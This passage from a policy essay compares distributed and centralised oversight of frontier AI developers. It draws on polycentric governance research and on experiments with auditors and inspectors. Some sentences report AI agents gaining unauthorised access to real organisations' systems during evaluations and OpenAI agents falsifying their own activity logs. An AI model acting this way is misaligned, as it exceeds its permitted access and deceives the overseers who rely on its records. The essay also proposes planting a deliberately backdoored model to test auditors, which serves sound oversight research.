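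A legislature can close the gap by making one body responsible for the cases no other body covers. Even if it caught only 70% of those cases, the total share that slip through would fall from 12.4% to about 5.4%.

### Vetoes and the two kinds of error

Overseers can also block safe models. Suppose that each of three overseers wrongly objects to 5% of safe models, and any one of them can veto a release. If their errors are independent, the chance that a safe model gets past all three is 0.95³, so they block about 14% of safe models.

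Heimann (1993), in *Understanding the Challenger Disaster*, extended Landau's theory to cover both type I and type II errors. He applied it to NASA's behaviour before and after the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. NASA could err by launching an unsafe shuttle or by grounding a safe one, and a structure that makes one error rarer can make the other more common.

Changing the voting rule shows the same trade-off for the three AI overseers, again assuming that they make mistakes independently:

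| Rule for stopping a release | Dangerous models released | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one overseer can stop it | 2.7% | 14.3% |
| At least two must agree to stop it | 21.6% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree to stop it | 65.7% | 0.01% |

The best rule depends on how common dangerous models are and how much harm each kind of error does. If 2 models in 100 are dangerous, moving from majority voting to individual vetoes would block about 13 more safe models and prevent about 0.4 dangerous releases, or roughly 35 wrongful blocks for each dangerous release prevented. That trade-off may be reasonable if the danger is an attack on water systems, but not if it is a small increase in spam. Fast review would reduce the harm from wrongful blocks, because a wrongly blocked model could return to the market sooner.

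The table also helps explain an ambiguity in the word "veto", which can mean the power to block a release or the power to block a stop order. If any overseer can veto a release, a captured one does limited damage because the others can still stop the model. But if every overseer must consent to a stop order, a captured one can protect a dangerous model by refusing. Freeman and Rossi likewise warn that where every agency holds a veto, capturing one could disable a larger regulatory scheme. A law that requires several agencies to act jointly against a developer may therefore be weaker than one that gives the power to a single agency.

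### Goals that are hard to measure

So far each overseer has had one goal, finding dangerous models. Real agencies have several, and these can conflict. Biber's *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) studies such agencies. Government Executive's *When Goals Collide* (2008) quotes his central claim that agencies "systematically underperform" on goals that are hard to measure and conflict with more measurable ones. An agency gets fewer rewards for achieving a goal when nobody can see whether it has succeeded.

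This is a problem for distributed oversight if it relies on agencies whose main work is something else. A bank supervisor, for example, can count the banks that met their capital requirements, but cannot easily count the AI accidents it prevented. Biber's argument also applies to a dedicated AI regulator, because some goals within "AI oversight" are easier to measure than others. Suppose that standard tests can detect four-fifths of dangerous models, and that the regulator misses only 2% of these. Suppose also that the other fifth behave dangerously only in long internal use, and that the regulator misses 40% of them. It would then miss 9.6% of dangerous models overall, although its published test results would suggest 2%.

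Supervising the overseer can strengthen this bias. In *Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight*, Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson (2007) modeled an agency whose overseer sees only some of the effort it puts into improving a regulation, and can only veto new regulations. They found that this oversight can improve regulations, but the agency puts too much effort into what the overseer can observe and too little into the rest. An AI standards body whose supervisor has only a veto might likewise produce long impact assessments and spend too little time trying to break its own tests. This is an analogy, since their model concerns government agencies, but the incentive would be similar.

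### Coordination as a remedy

Freeman and Rossi doubt that merging overseers will usually fix the gaps and conflicts between them, for three reasons. Congress seldom merges agencies, because congressional committees, interest groups and the agencies themselves defend existing arrangements. The president cannot carry out a large reorganisation alone. A merger may also leave the same problems inside the new agency. The Department of Homeland Security, for example, combined parts of more than forty agencies after 2001, but disputes over who should handle drug trafficking and immigration continued inside and outside the department.

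The first reason is weaker for frontier AI, because a new regulator could take on duties that no agency yet performs. The third still applies, because a dedicated regulator would have separate teams for cyber risks, biology and internal deployment, and someone would have to make sure they communicated.

Freeman and Rossi prefer to keep agencies separate and coordinate them. A statute can require an agency to consult another before acting, or agencies can sign an agreement that divides the work. They can also write rules jointly, and the White House can settle disputes between them. Nine agencies, for instance, agreed to replace separate reviews of electricity transmission lines with a process that had a lead agency and one environmental record. A similar process could help a developer facing several AI overseers.

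Their most detailed example is a joint rule by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) on vehicle emissions and fuel economy. The agencies formed joint technical teams, pooled data and examined each other's methods for estimating costs and benefits. NHTSA revised parts of its model using EPA research, and both agencies adopted common inputs, though each kept its own model. Car companies also had less room to play one agency off against the other.

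Common inputs reduce inconsistency, but if an input is wrong, both agencies will make the same mistake. In the running example, suppose coordination closes the 10% gap but introduces a shared cause for a fifth of the misses. The proportion of dangerous models that slip through falls from 12.4% to 7.4%. If the original gap were smaller than about 5%, however, the same coordination would let more dangerous models through. Overseers can reduce the risk of shared mistakes by sharing facts about a model, such as incident reports, while continuing to design their tests separately.

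Freeman and Rossi also accept that some functions should stay apart. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration sets and enforces American workplace safety standards, while a separate commission hears employers' challenges to its enforcement. If the two settled cases together beforehand, an employer's appeal would achieve little. A developer's appeal against a stop order would also achieve little if the AI regulator had already settled the case with the body hearing the appeal.

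They support coordination with legal analysis and selected examples, but don't measure and compare accidents or errors. They admit that interaction does not guarantee better decisions and that some agencies will refuse to cooperate, in which case they would have a central decision-maker settle the dispute. So even a strong version of distributed oversight may need somebody with authority over the other overseers, although that authority can be much narrower than a dedicated regulator's.

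### Conditions for failure

Distributed oversight is likely to fail under any of the following conditions, though a single regulator has a related weakness in each case.

1. The overseers rely on the same tests, data or contractors and therefore miss the same models. A single regulator is one point of error for everything it examines, unless it maintains separate teams that use different methods.
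2. The developer chooses who examines it. A single regulator removes that choice, but developers can then concentrate their lobbying and job offers on one agency, which makes capture more rewarding.
3. Some models or uses fall outside every overseer's remit. A single regulator's remit can cover all of them, yet the regulator may neglect secondary goals, especially those that are hard to measure.
4. Each overseer does less because it expects the others to catch what it misses. A single regulator has no colleagues to rely on, but nobody else will catch the dangerous models if it becomes careless.
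5. Too many overseers can block a safe model, or too many must agree before anyone can stop a dangerous one. A single regulator can decide faster, but its mistakes stand until a court or tribunal corrects them.
6. So many overseers hold weights or other secrets that a leak becomes likely. A single regulator gives thieves fewer targets, though one successful theft could expose several developers at once.

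## Polycentric governance and the conditions it depends on

Some arrangements with many overlapping authorities avoid these failures and last for decades. Researchers call this polycentric governance, in which several decision centres are formally independent but take account of one another. The idea comes from studies of American cities, and much of the later evidence comes from fisheries, forests and irrigation canals. Frontier AI differs from all of these, so it matters why the successful cases worked.

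### From city police to irrigation canals

Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren (1961) argued that a metropolitan area with many separate governments could work well. Many reformers at the time thought American metropolitan areas had too many governments, and wanted to replace this "crazy-quilt pattern" with a single dominant centre, an ideal the paper called "Gargantua". A small city can provide a service without producing it. For instance, it can hire a contractor to spray for mosquitoes and still decide how much spraying it wants.

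They also saw limits. Pasadena, near Los Angeles, could not control its smog because the causes extended beyond the city's boundaries. Separate governments would form a coherent system only to the extent that they competed, cooperated and made contracts, or could turn to "central mechanisms to resolve conflicts". So even the original case for many centres allowed for a central body to settle disputes.

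Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist married to the article's first author, Vincent Ostrom, tested the reformers' view on policing in the 1970s. In Indianapolis, Chicago and St Louis, she and her colleagues compared large city departments with smaller ones that served similar neighbourhoods. Other researchers repeated the comparison in Grand Rapids and Nashville. The researchers found no case in which a large centralised department outperformed the smaller ones across several measures. In a wider study of 80 metropolitan areas, two departments rarely provided the same service to the same people, and areas with many departments on patrol were more efficient.

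However, areas did better with only a few providers of radio communications and crime laboratory services. Testing a frontier model is more like crime laboratory work than police patrol, since it needs scarce experts and expensive equipment. The police studies may therefore support having few testing bodies, even though people usually cite them in favour of many.

Elinor Ostrom later turned to resources that many people share, such as fisheries and forests. Each user gains by taking more, but everyone loses if all of them do. Many scholars expected users to ruin such resources unless a government stepped in. In Nepal, her colleagues compared irrigation systems run by farmers with systems run by the government, controlling for environmental differences. The farmers' systems were in better repair, brought more water to the fields at the far end and produced more crops. The result held when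 the researchers expanded the comparison to 229 systems.

She hoped to identify the specific rules behind such successes but gave up, because the rules varied too much from place to place. Instead she found broader regularities in the systems that had lasted, which she called design principles:

1. Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
2. The rules suit local conditions, and users who benefit more also pay more.
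3. Most of the people whom the rules affect can help change them.
4. The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
5. Penalties start low and rise for repeat offenders.
6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply.
7. The government recognises the users' right to make their own rules.
8. In larger systems, small organisations work within bigger ones.

Other researchers later checked the principles against more than 100 studies, about two-thirds of which supported them.

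### When many centres form a system

In *Governing Complexity*, Carlisle (2018) presents a model, developed with Rebecca Gruby, that distinguishes an arrangement that merely has many decision centres from one that functions as a system. Ten AI overseers would form a system only if each changed its decisions in response to what the others did and learned.

A working polycentric system should have three advantages. Its centres can try different rules and copy the ones that succeed, they can fit their rules to local conditions, and if one centre fails, the others can carry on. To get these benefits, the centres must use different rules, operate at several levels and together cover the whole problem. They also need common ground rules, regular ways to compare experience, a way to hold decision-makers to account, and both formal and informal ways to resolve conflicts.

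Carlisle used the model to study a reef fishery in Palau, a Pacific island nation, where he interviewed 103 people. The fishery had several centres, but it lacked some of the supporting conditions and gained only part of the expected benefits. He also cites a study of infectious disease control in South Africa's Eastern Cape, where several bodies had the same or similar tasks. Citizens could not tell whom to blame, and officials had an incentive to leave the work to others, which is field evidence for the free-riding that Ting's model predicted.

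Maine's lobster fishery worked better. Local fishers control access and make many of the daily rules, while state law protects the breeding stock. The state has also intervened when local failures threatened the fishery. It acts as a backstop authority, a public body that can issue binding orders when other overseers fail.

### Unequal power among the centres

Critics object that accounts of polycentric governance give too little attention to power. Carlisle reviews research that found strong actors can dominate the forums where centres meet and skew the information there in their favour. Elinor Ostrom replied that having many centres gives people more chances to correct an abuse, because an opportunist who controls one level still has to deal with the others.

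Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) argue in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that a single institution gives lobbyists one target, but that when there are many institutions, only powerful actors can afford to send representatives to all of them. For example, the leading AI companies joined an expert group at the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, but seemed to give United Nations meetings lower priority.

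For frontier AI, Ostrom's reply is weak if all the overseers depend on the same few companies, but a legislature could reduce that dependence. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that all participating developers pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no company directly pays its own examiners.

### Testing the conditions on frontier AI

The evidence does not automatically carry over to AI. Carlisle does not claim that his model applies beyond natural resources, and Baldwin (2023), in *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, notes that researchers often study polycentric governance in water and marine systems.

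The biggest difference may be who suffers from a mistake. Farmers who ruin their canal lose their own harvest, but if a model breaks into a water utility, most of the victims will have had no part in building it. Developers are more like a city that discharges its sewage downstream, where the people affected have no vote. Developers might cooperate well with one another and still neglect everyone else, so the third design principle fails unless someone represents the public.

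The first principle mostly holds, since there are only about five frontier developers and everybody knows who they are. But the boundary disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights.

Developers also adjust to one another, but often by speeding up. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that each company can slow its own work but not its rivals', so all of them go faster than any thinks wise. Carlisle describes a similar problem in China's Pearl River basin, where intense competition for resources left the authorities less able to adapt. A law could change the incentive by setting the same limit for every developer, though only for those within its reach.

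The condition of shared information is less well met. Developers cannot see one another's internal tests the way farmers can see whether a neighbour is taking too much water. But they can learn from what others disclose. After OpenAI disclosed what its agents had done, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts of its own evaluations and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A law requiring prompt incident reports to every overseer and developer could make such learning routine.

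Monitoring AI developers is unlikely to become as easy as monitoring a canal. An outsider needs access to the company, experts who understand the results and enough computing power to run tests. The small number of developers makes monitoring easier, and the concentrated supply of computing power might too. Cihon and colleagues mention that supply as one thing a central body could govern.

An outside rule with weak monitoring can work less well than having no outside rule and letting people talk to each other. Researchers in Colombia asked villagers to play a game in which they decided how much time to spend harvesting a forest. In five villages, players could discuss the game face to face. In another five, a rule limited each player to the amount of time that was best for the group, with a 1-in-16 chance of inspection per round and a penalty for exceeding the limit. The villagers under the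 rule took more from the forest than those who could talk. The experiment did not test strong enforcement, and the villagers shared an interest in the forest that AI developers may not share with the public. Even so, the result is a reason not to give a regulator strict rules and too few inspectors.

Graduated sanctions and quick dispute resolution barely exist for frontier AI, but a legislature could create both. In June, the Commerce Department had no penalty ready that was milder than export controls. A statute could let an overseer start with a formal question, then move to a warning, a fine, a limit on who may use the model and finally a block. It could also set up a tribunal to hear objections quickly.

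Officials must also be willing to use the strongest penalty. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator. FINMA had broad powers and had worried about Credit Suisse for years. It used many of those powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

### Learning when a mistake may be permanent

SESYNC, an American centre for research on society and the environment, lists adequate time and resources among the things that help polycentric governance work. Time is the hardest condition to meet for frontier AI, because a developer may replace a model before anyone has finished assessing it. Farmers, by contrast, can revise a bad rule before the next season.

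Rosenbacke and colleagues call the resulting backlog "review debt". They want each developer to publish how long a model took to build and how long independent experts took to check it. The developer would also commit in advance to finishing certain checks before its next major step. Publishing these figures would not slow developers down, but a law could make the commitment binding and give overseers time to learn.

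Polycentric systems learn partly by letting one centre make a mistake while the others carry on. In an example of Elinor Ostrom's, independent authorities each manage the fishing on part of a coast. They are unlikely all to choose a bad policy at once, and each failure affects only its own part of the coast. Polycentric oversight of frontier AI could not guarantee a second try if a single dangerous release could harm everyone. If three overseers each supervise a different developer, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of error, the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%.

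Overseers can therefore experiment more safely with test methods or reporting forms than with the minimum standard for releasing a model's weights. Maine's division of labour would suit frontier AI better than three separate authorities. Several overseers could develop their own ways to examine models, while one public body enforced a common limit on irreversible mistakes.

### One international institution or many

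Cihon and colleagues compared centralised and fragmented international governance of AI, drawing on the history of trade, environmental and other agreements.

Political power and efficiency favoured centralisation. The World Trade Organization (WTO) became so influential that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Fragmented environmental agreements sometimes worked against each other. The treaty protecting the ozone layer encouraged countries to replace harmful chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons, which undermined climate agreements because they are potent greenhouse gases. Having many institutions also means paying for more meetings and experts, which can exclude poorer countries and civil society groups.

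Two other criteria favoured fragmentation. Central institutions are often slow to create and hard to change. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on tariff cuts, whereas the round of trade talks that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months. A powerful institution must also choose between strict rules and broad membership. The negotiators of the Paris climate agreement, for example, weakened its legal obligations so that the United States could join without Senate approval.

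The remaining two criteria, forum shopping and policy coordination, could favor either a central institution or separate ones. Forum shopping means choosing the institution most likely to give the desired result. It can help a country escape strict rules, but it can also help campaigners get around a deadlock, as they did when they took the landmine ban to a new forum. A central institution can make policy coordination easier, though separate institutions sometimes coordinate without central direction.

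Cihon and colleagues concluded that design matters more than the number of institutions. A well-designed central body with a manageable task could be better than fragmentation, but a bad one that nobody could reform might be worse. They recommended monitoring whether existing institutions have conflicting rules, whether they coordinate, and whether they fill gaps without being told to. Those tests would also be useful within one country, but the historical evidence applies less directly there because a national legislature can bind a company that objects, while a treaty usually needs the consent of the countries it binds.

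More recent work has not settled the matter. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* describes 2025 as the year when hopes for common global rules gave way to incompatible national rules. It predicts that much of the practical governance of AI will happen in places such as banks and hospitals. That is plausible for AI used in particular sectors, but governance in those places would do little about a dangerous model that a developer is still testing internally.

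Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, also favour a polycentric system, but they think today's patchwork is incoherent. Officials treat AI as a product in one law, a platform in another and infrastructure in a third, and each comparison brings its own rules. Most of the attention also comes after developers have made the important design choices. Their complaint supports Carlisle's distinction, since many rules and agencies have not by themselves produced a system. They propose sharing power among people, states, companies and AI systems, but the proposal is conceptual and they have not tested it.

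*From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) applies Elinor Ostrom's principles inside organisations that employ AI agents. In its theoretical model, the principles are ways to change agents' incentives so that the agents serve the organisation's goals. This could matter for internal deployment, which is hard for outside overseers to see. But it is unclear whether penalties that work on farmers would work on AI agents, especially as some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own activity logs in July.

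Rosenbacke and colleagues also call their answer polycentric, because no organisation controls every stage from computing power to deployment, but they want an independent supervisor who can stop certain actions, first under a contract and eventually under a law. They take the idea partly from the New York clearing house, an association of banks that supervised its members before the United States had a central bank. It examined banks when rumours spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed. Statutory supervision later took over. Expulsion was a serious threat to a bank that needed the other members to do business. A frontier developer that left a voluntary agreement could keep training its models, so legal supervision may have to come much sooner for AI than it did for banking.

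## Experiments and natural experiments on auditors and inspectors

The New York clearing house could threaten a bank with expulsion. Most private overseers have less power, and many depend on fees from the firms they examine. Economists have measured how much such arrangements matter, sometimes by persuading a government to change them for a randomly chosen half of the firms.

In a randomised experiment, a lottery decides which firms get a change, so later differences between the groups probably come from that change. In a natural experiment, researchers use a quirk of law or history that works somewhat like a lottery. The studies below cover factories, village roads, workplaces, banks, accountants and chemical companies. They are good evidence of how overseers respond to incentives, but the effects could be much larger or smaller for AI.

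### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required private pollution audits of its dirtier factories. The state's High Court introduced them because government inspections seemed to be failing. Each plant chooses and pays an auditor, who visits three times a year, measures the plant's air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

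The court saw the conflict of interest and added safeguards. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. These rules made little difference. Plants paid about $480 for an audit, but doing one properly at a typical textile mill would have cost roughly $800, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements. The regulator distrusted the reports and gave most of them only a token review.

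Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants over two years. They made four changes together:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
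- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned a bonus.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of ordinary plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but repeat readings showed that only 41% did. For 73% of the plants, the auditors reported readings just below the limit, which look compliant without looking too good. Across all pollutants, about 29% of their readings falsely showed compliance.

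The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more honestly at the plants with the new rules. So the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. Some cheating continued, since auditors under the new rules still reported more readings just below the limit than the engineers found.

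Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Part of that estimate comes from a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping their readings lowers it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues' explanation is that honest monitoring changed plants' behavior mainly where they had reason to fear penalties. The regulator ordered or threatened closure in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

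The experiment cannot show which of the four changes mattered most, because every treated plant got all of them. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on one another. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable. If nobody repeated the readings, an auditor could collect the higher fee and invent the numbers. Reported pollution jumped at treated plants when the bonus began, which is some separate evidence that the bonus had an effect, but that comparison was not randomised.

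American AI developers have promised under the September accord to hire external auditors. At first, the developers would choose and pay these auditors themselves, as firms in Gujarat did under the old system. The common fund that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose would solve the payment problem, but it would do less about the other incentives if developers could still pick a friendly auditor from a list and nobody repeated the auditor's tests.

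### Certain audits and watchful neighbours

Public auditors can be corrupt too, and in some countries reformers have put more hope in letting ordinary people watch officials. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested both approaches in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. The government's audit agency normally checked about 4% of such projects. In some randomly chosen areas, villages learned before construction that the agency would definitely audit them and read out its findings at a village meeting.

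Olken also tried to increase community monitoring. Some villages received hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained how they had spent the money. Others received the invitations with an anonymous comment form attached.

To measure theft, engineers dug holes in the finished roads and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel the builders had used. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. Olken compared the estimated cost of each road with what the village said it had spent. He had four short test roads built to find out how much material is lost without any theft.

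Where audits were unlikely, villages could not account for about 28% of their spending on the roads. Making an audit certain reduced the missing share by about eight percentage points. The invitations raised attendance at meetings by about 40%, but neither they nor the comment forms noticeably reduced the missing money overall.

Community monitoring worked in some cases. The invitations reduced missing wages but not missing materials, perhaps because workers wanted their own pay, while no individual lost much from a thin layer of gravel. The comment forms helped only when schools handed them out, which kept village leaders from steering the forms to their supporters.

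Both results have plausible counterparts in AI. Customers have a reason to complain when a model gives them bad answers, but they are unlikely to notice that it could disable a water utility. Employees might notice, and an anonymous reporting channel would probably work better if the company's managers did not run it.

Even when villages were certain to be audited, almost 20% of the money went missing. The auditors reported problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly procedural, such as missing receipts or a badly run tender, and rarely proved theft, and prosecutions were rare. Audits had the most effect where the village head faced re-election within two years, which suggests they work better when somebody can punish what they find. Officials facing audits also gave more of the jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not check. Olken thinks one kind of corruption may have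 replaced another, though relatives may have been more reliable workers.

Olken's engineers learned more by digging up the road than others did by counting receipts. An AI auditor could easily make the same mistake as the people who counted receipts, by checking whether a developer followed its own safety policy instead of whether the model is safe, because the first is much simpler to check.

Direct inspection by government has also worked well in a rich country. California's safety agency picks some workplaces for inspection at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee that the inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower costs for compensating injured workers. The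 researchers found no harm to jobs, sales or the firms' survival.

These inspectors monitored workplaces, judged what they saw and could penalise employers, so the study tests monitoring, assessment and control together. It supports public inspections over no inspections. It cannot show whether private inspectors with the same powers would have prevented as many injuries, because no workplace in the study had such inspectors.

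### Two supervisors for the same bank

Assessment is easier to isolate in American banking, where the law makes state and federal supervisors take turns examining many state-chartered banks at fixed intervals. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2014), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, used this rotation to compare the ratings that each supervisor gave. The bank and the rules stayed the same when the supervisor changed, and the bank could not choose which one came next.

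Federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors, who undid some of this by raising ratings more often. Under federal supervisors, banks also reported worse loans, lower returns and more capital relative to their risks. Agarwal and colleagues link state leniency to costly results, including more bank failures and less repayment of government aid. The evidence for this link is weaker than the evidence for the gap in ratings, because states with lenient supervisors may differ in other ways.

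The gap confirms an assumption behind regulatory arbitrage, that overseers with identical rules can differ enough for the choice of overseer to matter. American banks have some choice, since they can seek a state or a national charter. The rotation study compares supervisors, so it is evidence that banks have a reason to avoid strict ones, but it does not show how many choose a charter to do so.

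In an early version of the paper, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) thought that capture by the industry might explain some of the differences between states. By the next year, Agarwal and colleagues had found no support for corruption, including the "revolving doors" through which officials move into jobs at banks. To explain why the states were more lenient, they pointed to differences in staff and money, and in how much supervisors cared about the local economy. Similarly, a government worried about losing its lead in AI could be lenient even if no official was doing a developer a favour.

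Two of the four researchers worked at Federal Reserve banks when CSBS (2012), the association of state bank supervisors, sent them comments on the paper. This is some reason for caution, because the Federal Reserve is one of the federal supervisors in the comparison. But the fixed rotation makes it harder to choose cases that favor one side.

An AI overseer could copy the rotation, even with only a few developers, by having two assessors take turns examining the same developer. Large differences in their verdicts would mean that at least one was too strict or too lenient. But the early version of the bank study found that inconsistent supervision can delay corrections and make firms keep changing how they operate. For AI, it might be better for both assessors to examine a few of the same models at the same time.

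### When Congress abolished a specialised regulator

In banking, the more specialised overseer was sometimes the more lenient one. The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) was a dedicated regulator for savings banks, or "thrifts". After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress abolished it and moved its banks to other federal supervisors. The change affected a tenth of all US deposit-taking institutions, according to Granja and Leuz.

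Granja and Leuz, in *The Death of a Regulator*, found that supervision became stricter when banks moved from the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) to other regulators. The former OTS banks then increased their lending to small businesses by roughly 10% on average, despite a common fear that strict supervision reduces lending by making banks admit losses. The increase was largest among banks that had plenty of capital, and especially among those that changed their management practices after the switch. Granja and Leuz conclude that strict supervisors can push managers to fix problems that had been holding back lending.

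This case tests supervision as a whole, so we can't tell from it whether better assessment or firmer control made the difference. It is evidence against the assumption that a regulator that oversees a single industry will be tough on it.

This evidence does not establish that generalists regulate better. Congress abolished the OTS after a crisis in which supervision had been poor, so the agencies that replaced it may have had unusual room to improve. Those agencies were also experts in banking, and frontier AI has no comparable group of experienced public supervisors to take over from a failed agency. Lending is also an imperfect measure of good supervision because a bank can lend more by being reckless, although that is less likely here because the increase was concentrated in well-capitalised banks.

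Granja and Leuz cite a poll in which leading economists named flawed regulation and supervision as the most important cause of the 2008 crisis. The poll shows only opinion, but that opinion explains why Congress was willing to abolish a supervisory agency, which governments seldom do.

### Who inspects the auditors

American accounting firms used to check the quality of one another's audits, a system called peer review. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 replaced peer review of public companies' auditors with inspections by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). As Duflo and colleagues describe it, the board is a private non-profit corporation, but it decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and sets fines.

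Companies continued to choose and pay their auditors. Three former heads of the SEC had asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not do so. The reform changed who oversees auditors more than who hires them. In the terms used here, it is mainly a reform of review, because the board's inspectors look at audits that are already finished.

The effect of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is hard to measure among American companies because it has to inspect all their auditors, which leaves no uninspected group for comparison. Foreign companies listed in the United States also need an auditor that the board can in principle inspect, but some governments forbid it to inspect auditors in their countries. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors that the board could inspect with those it could not.

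Audits were better where the board had access, judging by signs such as auditors' willingness to warn that a client might fail or had weak internal controls. Lamoreaux found no observable difference between the two groups before inspections began, which makes it less likely that the countries barring inspectors had worse auditors all along. Inspections also improved audits in countries that already had an audit regulator, as Landau would have expected from adding a second overseer.

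These results support adding a public check on auditors. They support the decision to replace peer review only indirectly, because they do not directly compare the board with peer review. An auditor that the board could not inspect might have had a strict local inspector or none. Developers that test one another's models would be using a form of peer review, and if they feared retaliation in the next round, they would have more reason than accountants to go easy on one another.

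In *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality for non-US-listed foreign clients?*, Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) examined companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but used auditors registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The companies' audits improved after the board first inspected their auditors, beyond any effect of the threat of inspection. The auditors seem to have applied what they learned to clients that the board was not responsible for protecting.

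*Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2015) examines whether inspections made company accounts more credible to investors. The inspections reached different companies at different times, so the paper compares companies already under the new system with those still waiting. Share prices reacted more strongly to announcements of unexpected profits once companies were under the new system, as would be expected if inspections made accounts more credible.

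The Gujarat results are less encouraging about whether improvements spread, because the same audit firm could be honest at one plant and dishonest at another, depending on the rules. But when someone had recently repeated one of their readings, auditors became more accurate at ordinary plants too, perhaps because they realised that those readings might also be checked. An AI auditor that works for several developers may likewise become more careful with all of them after an inspection, if it does not know which of its reports the inspector will look at.

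### An industry code without penalties

Firms can also write their own standards and promise to follow them. The American chemical industry tried this with Responsible Care, which its main trade association launched in 1989. The industry needed to repair its reputation after the deadly chemical accident at Bhopal in 1984. Nash notes that trade associations have adopted environmental codes only in industries that the public or the government distrusts or considers unsafe. Frontier AI fits that pattern well, given its recent security incidents and voluntary accord.

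King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the pollution records of members and non-members of Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme that set standards but had no explicit sanctions for members who did not follow them. They found no sign that members improved faster than non-members, and some evidence that they improved more slowly. They concluded that effective self-regulation is difficult to sustain without explicit sanctions.

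Companies were not randomly assigned to the programme, so some of the difference may come from the kind of company that joins. This weakens the evidence that the programme itself slowed improvement, but who joins can also be a problem. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses the danger of adverse selection, in which a programme attracts firms that want its good reputation because their own records are poor. Members may also relax after joining, or leave the costly improvements to others while sharing the better reputation.

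The industry argued that the study was out of date, saying it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). This is a fair objection to using the results against the later programme. It also suggests that the industry accepted part of the criticism, since the original design lacked outside verification.

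*The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, the Tuck School of Business's account of King's work, is more hopeful about industry codes than the original study. Effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and they have clear, impartial checks, often by third parties. Responsible Care is therefore a poor argument against a body like FINRA, which has penalties and a public supervisor. It is a better argument against relying on the voluntary September accord, although the accord does include external auditors.

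### What carries over to five developers

The conflict of interest in Gujarat would probably also arise in AI auditing, and it could be worse. A Gujarat audit team could take at most 15 plants a year, so a fully booked team that lost one plant lost about 7% of its work. An auditor that examined all five frontier developers would lose 20% of its clients if one left, and would have difficulty replacing it.

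A market with few auditors might work better, because a large, well-known firm has a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept this but point out that even very concentrated markets in the United States have performed poorly without public oversight. They cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the first agency had more business at stake with the company being rated.

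Random assignment would need some adjustment for AI, because an auditor needs time to learn how a developer's models and internal systems work, and changing auditors for every model would waste effort. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in complicated fields such as financial auditing. But longer assignments also give auditors time to become friendly with the people they are judging, and a fixed end date would only partly solve that.

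Repeating an auditor's work is harder for AI than for pollution. In Gujarat, a second team could take another sample with the same equipment and compare the two readings. If two teams test an AI model and only one finds a way to make it attack a water utility, the other may have lied, or may just have been less skilled or less lucky. Paying auditors to agree with the repeat test could also encourage them all to use the same methods, which would bring back common-cause failure.

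A government could test auditors by planting a known fault. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which the person in charge randomly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For frontier AI, a trusted developer or laboratory could train a model to behave dangerously in certain situations and send it to auditors alongside ordinary models. An auditor that missed the behaviour would have been careless or not good enough, and the government would want to know either way. The test would cover only dangers that somebody had thought to plant.

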